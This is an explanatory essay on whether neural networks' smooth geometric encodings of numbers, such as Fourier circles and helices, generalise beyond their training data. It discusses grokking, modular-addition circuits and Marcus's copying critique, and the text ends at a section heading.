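# Do neural networks' smooth geometric representations of arithmetic, algebra, logic and language generalise beyond their training data?

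## What it means for a network to map symbols smoothly

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which training adjusts using examples. It works on vectors, or lists of numbers, and its internal arithmetic is continuous, so a slight change in the input vector changes the output only slightly. Integer arithmetic, formal logic and grammar, by contrast, are symbolic domains, with discrete objects and exact rules. For example, no integer lies between 17 and 18, and 17 + 26 is exactly 43. A network that does sums has to turn symbols into points in a continuous space, compute there, and turn the result back into symbols.

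Researchers have found that these points often form orderly shapes in trained networks. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, lists loops for numbers, weekdays and months, and smooth curves for historical years. Researchers disagree about what the shapes show. Some take them as evidence that networks learn the rules of a domain. Others hold that a smooth map only fills in between training examples, and a third group holds that the vectors contain a hidden structure of symbols. Judging between these views requires a few definitions, and the number 17 can illustrate most of them.

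### From symbol to vector

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and the model receives these tokens rather than characters. Different models cut numbers differently. Llama 2 splits a number into single digits, while GPT-4 takes chunks of three digits from the left (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Newer Llama versions also have a token for every number of one to three digits (*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026). So 17 is one token in Llama 3.1 and two tokens, "1" and "7", in Llama 2.

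The network then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs, in a table with one entry per vocabulary item. The embedding passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer updates the vector by adding the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is computed from that token's vector alone. The vector at a given layer is the token's representation at that layer. In GPT-J, a 2021 model that recurs in this literature, it has 4,096 coordinates. A forward pass is one run of the network from the input to the next output token.

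The way a tokeniser splits numbers affects which numbers have their own embeddings. Llama 3.1 has an embedding for 17, but Llama 2 splits it into "1" and "7". Llama 2's embedding of "7" is the same in 17, 47 and 7, so the model has no representation of seventeen until attention brings information about the "1" to the position of the "7". *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that the two kinds of model learn different tasks, because a model with multi-digit tokens must produce a whole short answer in one forward pass, while a model with single-digit tokens needs to produce only the next digit. Every vocabulary also covers only a limited range of numbers. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the right splits 13215 into 13 and 215, which, as *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) points out, amounts to writing the number in base 1000. Even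 a perfect map of the tokens from 0 to 999 therefore has no point for 13215.

### 17 on a line, in digits and on circles

The simplest smooth way to represent 17 is as a point on a line, between 16 and 18. We usually write 17 as two digits, 1 and 7. This notation is exact but not smooth, because 19 and 20 are neighbours yet share no digits.

A third code places numbers on circles. For a chosen period T, the number n has the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), a pair called a Fourier feature. As n increases, the point moves round the circle and returns to its start after T steps, so its position encodes the remainder when n is divided by T. The periods that matter most for language models are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the number 17 has the following positions on their circles.

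| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle | Coordinates (cos, sin) | Numbers from 0 to 99 at the same point | Angle between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | all 50 odd numbers | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 20 (2, 7, 12, 17, …) | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 10 (7, 17, 27, …) | 36° |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | (0.48, 0.88) | 17 alone | 3.6° |

An odd number with remainder 2 on division by 5 must end in 7, so the first two circles already fix the position on the period-10 circle. The period-100 circle then picks 17 out of 7, 17, 27 and the rest. In exact arithmetic, the period-100 circle alone would identify 17. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* uses this same example and calls it an open question why networks also have the smaller circles, but the likely reason is precision. On the period-100 circle, 17 and 18 are only 3.6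 degrees apart, so a little noise will confuse them, while on the period-2 circle they are 180 degrees apart.

Together the four circles repeat every 100, so 17, 117 and 217 have the same position on all of them, and the network must use something else to tell them apart. (Circles whose periods share no common factor take longer to repeat. With periods of 7, 9 and 11, they repeat only every 693.) The ambiguity also appears in practice. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B which month is six months after August (the eighth month, so the sum is 14). When they transplanted part of the resulting internal state into an addition prompt, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose.

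A line can supply what the circles lack. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the representation of a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)],

where the list has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle, and C is a fitted matrix that places them in the network's own space. A line and one circle make a corkscrew, hence the name. In principle the first entry separates 17 from 117. In GPT-J, though, the main linear trend breaks sharply at 100, so one cannot take a line fitted to the numbers below 100 and simply prolong it.

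Lines, circles and helices are all manifolds, which are curves or surfaces of few dimensions inside the network's high-dimensional space. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines such a manifold as the set of vectors produced by a continuous map from a concept's possible values, where no two values map to the same vector. An interval of values then becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop and a rectangle becomes a sheet, possibly bent through many dimensions. The bending is useful because later layers read a representation largely through weighted sums of its coordinates. If numbers lie on a straight line, no weighted sum can separate odd numbers from even ones, but one can if the representation includes a period-2 coordinate, which alternates between two values as the numbers increase.

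Integers are discrete, and Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) note in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that a discrete set of m values maps to m separate points, not to a curve. Since a curve can be drawn through any finite set of points, the claim that the integers lie on a helix is informative only if the helix's formula is much simpler than a list of the points and also predicts points that were not used to fit it. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that holding some numbers back from the fit made no meaningful difference, and that a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the model's answers. A smooth map is therefore an encoding that places related symbols near one another on a continuous line, curve or surface, though the network's representations may only ever occupy scattered points on it.

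A periodic pattern is also weaker evidence than a readable circle. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. A simple classifier could recover the last digit well from a transformer's embeddings (scoring 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect). It did no better than chance on the embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger. The paper's proof that a peak doesn't guarantee a recoverable digit uses a toy case in which each number has the single coordinate A × (last digit) + B × (remaining digits), so that 17 becomes 7A + B. When B is small, the numbers ending in 7 are close together. As B grows, they spread out among the other numbers, but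 the peak stays in the same place.

### Kinds of generalisation

"Generalises" can mean several things. Suppose we train a network on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in ordinary digits, and hold back some pairs.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The pair, within the range | 17 + 26, where each number occurred in training but never the two together |
| The size of a value | 17 + 526 |
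| The length of the input | 17 + 13215 |
| The format | 17.0 + 26.0 |
| The combination of known parts | (17 + 26) × 3, after separate training on addition and multiplication |

A held-out test uses unseen pairs from the same range and format as the training data. An out-of-range test uses larger values, longer inputs or deeper structures, and success on longer inputs is called length generalisation. Whether a larger number also makes the input longer depends on the tokeniser. Going from 17 to 526 adds no token in Llama 3.1 but adds one in Llama 2, so the same experiment can test only larger values in the first model but both larger values and longer inputs in the second.

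A new format is not always harder. Singh and Strouse raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at adding seven- to nine-digit numbers from 75.6% to 97.8% just by putting commas in the numbers, which forced the tokeniser to group digits from the right. For new combinations, *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) distinguishes systematicity, which is recombining known parts and rules, from productivity, which is handling sequences longer than any in training. A bracketed sum tests systematicity, and nesting the brackets ever deeper also tests productivity.

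Researchers often find it hard to tell which test they are running on a large language model, because they don't know which sums its training text contains. The clearest evidence comes from networks whose training range they chose themselves.

### Exact match and digit accuracy

Exact match counts an answer as right only if every digit or symbol is right, while digit accuracy gives partial credit, so the two can differ widely. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs 425.925535321 instead of 31415.92653582, which scores 0 on exact match and 0.62 on digit match.

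The gap between per-digit accuracy and exact-match accuracy widens as answers get longer. If each digit has an independent 95% chance of being right, a twenty-digit answer has only a 36% chance of being entirely right. Real errors are seldom independent, and exact-match accuracy can be even lower. Singh and Strouse found that when the answer had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 reliably got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Most of an answer could therefore be correct, but only about 8% of answers were entirely correct.

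Digit accuracy does not measure how close an answer is to the correct one. An answer of 99 to 17 + 83 = 100 is off by one but has no correct digits, while an answer of 93 to 17 + 26 = 43 is off by fifty but has one of its two digits correct. Exact match is the appropriate score for a domain with exact rules, although it is harsh. Digit accuracy helps diagnose where an answer went wrong.

### Probes and interventions

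A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's representations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates plus a constant. Researchers might train one on the representations of many numbers, labelled with their last digits, and then check whether it returns 7 for 17. If it does, the representation encodes the last digit in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

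A powerful probe may memorise its training labels, so high accuracy alone does not show that the network represents the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control in which the probe is retrained on randomly assigned labels to see how much of its accuracy remains. Even if the probe passes this control, its accuracy is only evidence of a correlation. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe of BAGEL, a multimodal model, was at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, yet changing the representation along the probed direction had no selective effect on the output. A probe's failure does not show that the information is absent, either. A linear probe cannot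 read a number's parity from its position on a number line, although the position determines the parity.

Testing whether a network uses a shape requires an intervention, in which researchers change a representation and check whether the output changes as predicted. The most common intervention is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains step by step. For example, researchers run the model on 17 + 26 and save the vector at the token 17. They then run it on 14 + 26, replace the vector at 14 with the saved one, and see whether the answer moves from 40 to 43. If it does, the patched vector was sufficient to carry the difference. Patching the other way, from the altered prompt into the original, tests whether the vector was necessary. To test the circles specifically, researchers change only the circle coordinates.

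The path along which a representation is changed also matters. On the period-100 circle, 17 and 67 are opposite each other, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is the centre, which represents no number. Goodfire saw the effect in a small network that predicted pictures of a car on a hill. Moving the network's representation along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly, while moving it in a straight line between points on the curve produced garbled pictures.

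Interventions can produce both false negatives and false positives. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the answer, disabling one changes nothing, even though the network uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can produce the predicted output by activating a dormant pathway that plays no part in normal operation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a forceful edit may also cause "collateral damage" to the representation. Patching supports conclusions only about the kinds of prompt tested, so even a careful experiment on the numbers from 0 to 99 doesn't show how the network handles 117.

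### Three separate claims

A network can arrange symbols on a circle without having mastered arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it works out "six months after August" by ordinary addition rather than by turning that circle. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes extra training that made the last digit of a sum highly readable from a model's representations, but exact-match accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits.

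We can ask three questions about any network and any symbolic domain. Do the network's representations lie on a smooth shape? Does its output depend on that shape? Do the shape and the exact answers computed with it extend beyond the training data, to larger values, longer inputs, new formats or new combinations?

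## The case that networks learn a rule as a shape

On the most confident view, the answer to all three questions is yes, because a network that trains long enough on a domain rebuilds the domain's structure as geometry and computes with that geometry. It can therefore answer cases it never saw. Goodfire argues that networks form such geometry because all training data come from a structured world, and a network has to model huge amounts of them with a limited number of weights, which pushes it towards compact descriptions of the data's regularities. In Goodfire's example, January appears in much the same contexts as December and February, and in rather different ones from July, and a loop captures that pattern compactly. Goodfire compares such shapes to the data structures of an ordinary program, like stacks and lookup tables, and holds that nobody can understand a network's computations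 without knowing the shapes they work on.

To produce right answers, a network also needs an operation on the shape that matches the rule of the domain. For clock arithmetic, that operation is rotation. A turn of 90 degrees followed by one of 300 degrees ends at 30 degrees, just as ten hours after three o'clock is one o'clock. If a network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles, it gets the right answer for any two points on the circle, whether or not that pair appeared in training.

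The best evidence that networks learn a rule as a shape comes from modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way, with a modulus of 12. The networks are small, and researchers can choose exactly which sums to train them on and then examine how the trained networks work internally.

### Filling in a table of meaningless symbols

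Power, Burda and colleagues started this line of work with *Grokking* (2022). They made tables with a row and a column for each remainder modulo 97, where each cell held the result of an operation such as addition or division. They trained a two-layer transformer on a random share of the cells and tested it on the rest. Each remainder was a separate token, so the input contained no digits and nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the non-zero remainders modulo 97 even produce the same table once the tokens are relabelled, so nothing in the training data distinguishes the two.

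The network trained on half the cells of the division table and fitted them almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the hidden cells hardly moved for about 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly perfect around the millionth. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table for rearranging five objects, when the network trained on 25–30% of the cells, removing another 1% lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. Weight decay, a setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training, more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings they tried.

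They also plotted the output weights of networks trained on modular addition. In some plots, the remainders formed a ring that could be traced by repeatedly adding 8. The network must have learned this order from the equations alone.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. Their main network was a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113. It trained on about 3,830 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and soon fitted them. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the remaining sums rose to nearly 100%.

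The method it had found begins with Fourier features. The embedding of n holds cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of full turns that the point makes as n runs through all 113 values, so the period is 113/k. To add a and b, the network combines their coordinates according to two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

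sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the point at the angle of the sum, with no need to work out the angle itself. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at angle zero, so the candidate with the highest score is the c that equals a + b up to a multiple of 113.

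Modulo 12 with k = 1, the numbers sit 30 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock face. So 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 9 is at 270 degrees, with coordinates (0, −1). The first identity gives (−0.5 × 0) − (−0.87 × −1) = −0.87, and the second gives (−0.87 × 0) + (−0.5 × −1) = 0.5. The point (−0.87, 0.5) is at 150 degrees, which is 240 + 270 = 510 degrees minus a full turn. This is the position of 5, the correct answer, since 8 + 9 = 17 and 17 − 12 = 5. The candidate 5 scores 1, its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.87, and 11, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

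Multiplying a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b is awkward for a neural network because its layers mostly form weighted sums. Attention can do it by multiplying the vector at one token by a weight that depends on the other number. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads (separate attention units within the layer) do this, each at one frequency. The scoring step is easier because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each candidate c, so the output weights can store them.

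These formulas need only the positions of the 113 numbers on the circle. Each number appears in about 34 training sums as the first term and about 34 as the second, which is plenty to fix its position. Once the positions are fixed, the formulas give the right answer to all 12,769 sums. The network gets unseen sums right by the same calculation as the sums it trained on, which is what proponents of this view mean by learning a rule.

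### Why one circle is not enough

A single circle has the same weakness here as the period-100 circle had for 17 and 18. Modulo 113 with k = 1, the nearest wrong answers are 3.2 degrees away and score cos(3.2°), about 0.9985, which is only 0.0015 below the right answer. A higher frequency does not help by itself. Because 113 is prime, every frequency spreads the numbers over the same 113 positions in a different order, so some wrong answer is always one position away from the right one. With k = 14, the answers that are off by 8 are one position away, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one position short of a full turn.

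Those answers lie almost opposite the right one on the circle with k = 35. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the wrong answers lose nearly all their advantage. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies, and the table shows what happens when all five count equally.

| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
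| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Off by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| Off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| Off by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are those off by 16, so the margin grows from 0.0015 to about 2.4. A continuous code can therefore pick out one exact symbol by a wide margin, at least when there are few candidates.

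These maps are smooth but unusual, because being close on one of the circles has little to do with being close in value. In the table, an answer that is off by one scores poorly on four of the five circles and has a worse total than one that is off by 16.

The evidence from interventions is strong. Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's output scores one at a time. Deleting any of the five raised the error sharply, while deleting any other did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the error on unseen sums by 70%, so the components outside the circles had been noise. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies.

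### How the circles arise in training

The general thesis is about training pressure, and Nanda and colleagues also examined how the network changed during training. At many points they removed the five frequencies the finished network uses from the scores and measured the error on the training sums. For the first 1,400 passes this made little difference, because the network was memorising. Over the next 8,000 passes removing them increased the error more and more, which means the network was coming to rely on the circles even for sums it had memorised. Accuracy on unseen sums stayed low throughout. It jumped well after the circles had formed, in a third phase that lasted until about pass 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

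On this account, weight decay favours the circles because they solve the task with smaller weights than a memorised list does. These networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any device that discourages needlessly complicated solutions). Power and colleagues, however, got their most striking example of grokking without weight decay. Some pressure towards simple solutions may be necessary, but it need not come from weight decay.

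The form of the solution seems to come from the addition table. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, analyse two-layer networks through the statistics of the training sums that shape the first corrections to the weights. For modular addition, a + b, these statistics amount to cyclic shifts, since raising a by one moves the answer on by one, whatever b is. Sines and cosines are the patterns that a shift only rotates, so each frequency can grow almost independently of the others, and the network ends up with a few clean ones. This is a small example of Goodfire's thesis in which the step from the structure of the data to the shape is worked out mathematically.

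The training data alone do not determine which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features that win out to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start. This is consistent with the different frequencies in the five networks of Nanda and colleagues. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency. This rules out the simplest claim, that training on modular addition always produces single-frequency neurons, but it does not cover larger networks, where neurons can divide the frequencies among themselves.

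### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Networks that arrange numbers on circles can add them by more than one method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so its attention could not multiply a by b. Both arranged the numbers on circles. The first behaved like the network of Nanda and colleagues, whose method Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The second used a method they call the pizza.

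The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the midpoint between 8 (240 degrees) and 9 (270 degrees) lies at 255 degrees, just inside the rim. The midpoint between 0 and 5, which have the same sum modulo 12, lies in the opposite direction, at 75 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 150 degrees, the position of 5. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line. It can do this with absolute values, which are far easier for it to compute than products.

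The price is a weak spot at the centre. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and the score of a candidate shrinks by the same factor:

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On the clock, 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 1 and 7. The method therefore cannot tell the two sums apart, although their answers are 10 and 8. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the second network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention got 100%.

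They also found networks with other arrangements, including lines and looping curves, and networks that ran several imperfect pizzas in parallel. Small changes in the settings could switch a network from one method to another. This is a problem for the view that the structure of a domain dictates the solution, because networks learned several solutions to the same table of sums.

Two 2025 papers argue that the methods are variants of one. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) liken what the networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose c lies between 0 and 90, leaves 3 on division by 7 and leaves 10 on division by 13. The first clue allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.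 A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors that could give exact clues like these. A neuron tuned to one frequency gives an approximate clue instead, because it is active when the answer lies on a certain arc of that frequency's circle. Few answers lie on the right arcs of several circles at once, and adding the neurons' contributions singles out one. On this account, clock and pizza differ only in how they compute the clues.

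This account predicts how many circles a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with frequencies chosen at random, the number of circles needed for a safe margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a 90% chance that the right answer beats every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score, their formula gives 6 circles for a modulus of 113 and 13 for a modulus of a million. In the networks they trained, the number of circles closely followed a logarithmic curve across moduli of very different sizes. The exception was a plain network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings. It learned every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

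Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* and dispute that the clock occurs in practice. They examined 703 trained networks and found that, in the first layer after attention, the designs that supposedly produce clocks and pizzas form practically the same filled disc. The clock network that Zhong and colleagues released also formed one. In a third design, which takes in the two embeddings side by side, the first layer forms a doughnut-shaped surface, and flattening that surface in a particular way gives the disc.

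The newer work has the broader evidence, but some of the disagreement may come from looking at different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the methods mainly by their effects on the output, whereas the discs are in the first layer, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accept that later layers can turn a disc into a circle. The dispute matters less for generalisation than it might seem, because all sides find that these networks encode remainders periodically and combine several frequencies to single out the answer. It is more of a warning that researchers can't tell from a ring in the embeddings which computation follows.

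### Other groups and other number bases

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, roughly a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a much less orderly group, in which the order of the steps matters. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the analysis to such groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) and proposed that networks assign each element a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the clock method multiplies rotations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then analysed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found that they used cosets instead. Cosets are blocks of elements that behave alike, as the numbers 1 and 4 do modulo 6 if only the remainder on division by 3 matters. In Power and colleagues' early plots, the 120 rearrangements had also gathered into clusters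 that were cosets. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will turn up for every group, but they have not examined the many groups between modular addition and rearrangements.

In all of these tasks the symbols are bare labels. When a network reads numbers as digits, the base they are written in affects how soon it generalises. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The transformers needed about 400 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy on unseen ones in base 6, and about 6,000 in base 8. The difference comes from carrying. When a number is tripled in base 6, the carry out of each digit depends only on that digit, not on the incoming carry. In base 8 the incoming carry can matter: the digit 5 gives 15,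 which carries 1, but an incoming carry of 1 makes it 16, which carries 2. A low digit can therefore affect many higher ones. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted the ordering of the bases before training. When she replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, the multiples of 5 became the easy bases, as expected if carrying is the cause.

Networks reached full accuracy in every base when given enough training numbers. The long delay appeared only when the training set was small. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), which treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, is her source for the idea of a critical dataset size, and her results fit it. They also qualify the general thesis, because a network learns from the domain as the notation presents it. Her training and test numbers all came from the range 1 to 200,000.

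### An arithmetic with nothing outside it

Experiments on modular addition show that a network can infer a rule's structure from examples, store it as a shape and use that shape to answer questions that were not in its training data. This is hard to dismiss as interpolation between neighbours, because the symbols had no order to begin with and the network had to construct the space in which some of them are neighbours. But saying that the network "learns the rule" overstates the result.

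Each remainder has its own trained token, so the network for modulo 113 accepts only the numbers 0 to 112. If someone added a token for 113, its embedding would be random, with no set place on the circles, until further training moved it. The modulus is also fixed, because all the frequencies are multiples of 1/113. The held-out sums therefore test only new pairs of numbers that the network saw in training.

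Defenders can fairly reply that a network that gets almost all of 12,769 sums right after seeing 30% of them has mastered the domain, and that a rule for a finite domain has nothing further to cover. But modular addition is the most favourable case there is, because the circle has exactly the structure of the rule and, since it closes on itself, no sum can leave it. The description of a Fields Institute talk on this research, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, says the task's simplicity offers "analytical clarity impossible elsewhere". That is a good reason to study the task, but also a reason for caution in applying the results to other domains.

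Training does not always recover a domain's structure, even when the domain is a finite table. Power and colleagues trained networks on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. The networks memorised the training examples but never generalised within the training time allowed, even when given 95% of the table. Networks did generalise on a stranger-looking operation, which divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, so it is hard to tell from a formula whether a network will generalise.

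Ordinary addition is also a harder case because integers do not wrap around, even though language models place them on circles too. Modulo 113, 112 + 1 is 0, which the network has seen dozens of times, but in ordinary addition, adding 1 to the largest number in the training data gives a number the network has never seen.

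## The case that smooth maps only fill in between examples

On the opposing view, networks start to fail just past the largest number in their training data because a smooth map only fills in between training examples. This may be enough for a network to pass every held-out test, but the map doesn't determine what happens further out. In older work, cognitive scientists argue that rules need either representations with parts or operations that apply to any input, and that ordinary networks learn neither. More recent mathematical work describes what trained networks do beyond the edge of their data.

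### Thoughts built from parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argue against connectionism, the theory that the human mind is a network of simple units and does not work by operating on structured strings of symbols. They start from the observation that anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know how to say only one of these, since one can learn any line of a phrase book without learning the others.

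"John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase can make a sentence, so anyone who has mastered this pattern can form both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity and extend it to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the only explanation they see is that the two thoughts have the same parts. A network might instead have one unit for "John as lover" and another for "the girl as loved", with nothing to ensure that it also had units for "John as loved" and "the girl as lover". Likewise, a network with unrelated units for "17 as first number" and "17 as second number" might get 17 + 26 right and 26 + 17 wrong.

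The argument shows only that being a network doesn't guarantee learning both sentences, so a network may still learn them. The modular-addition networks got nearly all the unseen pairs right, so networks can be systematic over a finite set of symbols if they train on enough of the combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this, because they allow that a network may implement a symbol system, as a computer chip does. Tensor products, which build one vector out of symbols and their roles, are the best-known proposal for how a network might do this.

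### A network that cannot copy a 1

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, tested a related objection using one of the simplest possible rules, returning the input unchanged. His network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, and its inputs were ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 of them, it soon copied them correctly. When he trained it only on the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and then gave it the odd number 1111111111, it returned 1111111110. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples made no difference. In informal tests with five-digit numbers, people consistently copied the final 1.

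The cause lies in the rule for updating the weights. Marcus used backpropagation, the standard training method, which changes each weight leading into an output unit as follows:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

The change to a weight in an earlier layer is also proportional to the activation of the unit that feeds into it. The input unit for the last digit has an activation of 0 in every training example, so the weights leaving it keep their random starting values throughout training.

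The output unit for the last digit learns only to stay off, because its target is 0 in every training example. Suppose it currently outputs 0.5, a hidden unit feeding it has an activation of 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. The error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125, so the weight between the two units changes by 0.1 × −0.125 × 0.8 = −0.01. Every later example lowers the weight further, until the output is close to 0 for practically any input.

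Meanwhile the other nine output units are learning to copy, but this doesn't directly affect what the tenth learns, because the two formulas contain no terms for other output units. All ten share the hidden layer, so the other nine can influence which features it computes. But each output unit must still learn separately how to use those features, and the tenth never gets an example where the answer is 1.

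Marcus defines the training space as all the inputs made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training. If a network is trained only on even binary numbers, this space includes even numbers it has not seen but no odd numbers, because the last digit was never 1 in training. More training does not help unless it covers the missing value in the same task. Marcus trained one network to copy both even and odd numbers, and then to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It failed to reverse odd numbers, whereas people who learn that WXH becomes HXW have no trouble turning SOC into COS.

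The network's answer is reasonable. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, points out that the last digit of the training outputs is never 1, and that the network continues this pattern. People continue a different pattern, in which all the digit columns behave alike.

Elman's reply, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), compared such a network to a cat raised without ever seeing horizontal stripes, whose visual neurons never come to respond to them. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a network can use a familiar word in a new position. He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial language. In the training sentences, "boy" appeared as a subject but never as an object. Early in training, the network predicted "boy" much less strongly than other words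 for humans after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 training steps it predicted "boy" there too, because "boy" had otherwise appeared in much the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the network had come to represent all four words similarly.

This smooth map is useful, and it answers the charge that networks cannot use known words in new positions, but it does not answer Marcus's main point. Elman's network assigns a word to an existing category, whereas copying requires a different output for each new input, which no existing category can supply. The comparison with the cat is also weaker than it looks, because Marcus's network had already been trained on the digit 1 in nine other places. Its design had no link between those places and the tenth.

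A better reply is to change the encoding. If one unit holds the value of the whole number and one weight connects it to one output unit, the network learns to copy by setting that weight to 1. It needs only a few examples to do this, and then copies any number, odd or even, however large. Marcus accepts this, but argues that the unit is a memory register and the connection a copy instruction, so the network implements symbol manipulation and is no alternative to it. His objection matters for his theory of the mind, but the network does generalise, though only because someone chose an encoding in which the rule is a straight line.

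### Networks as fitted curves

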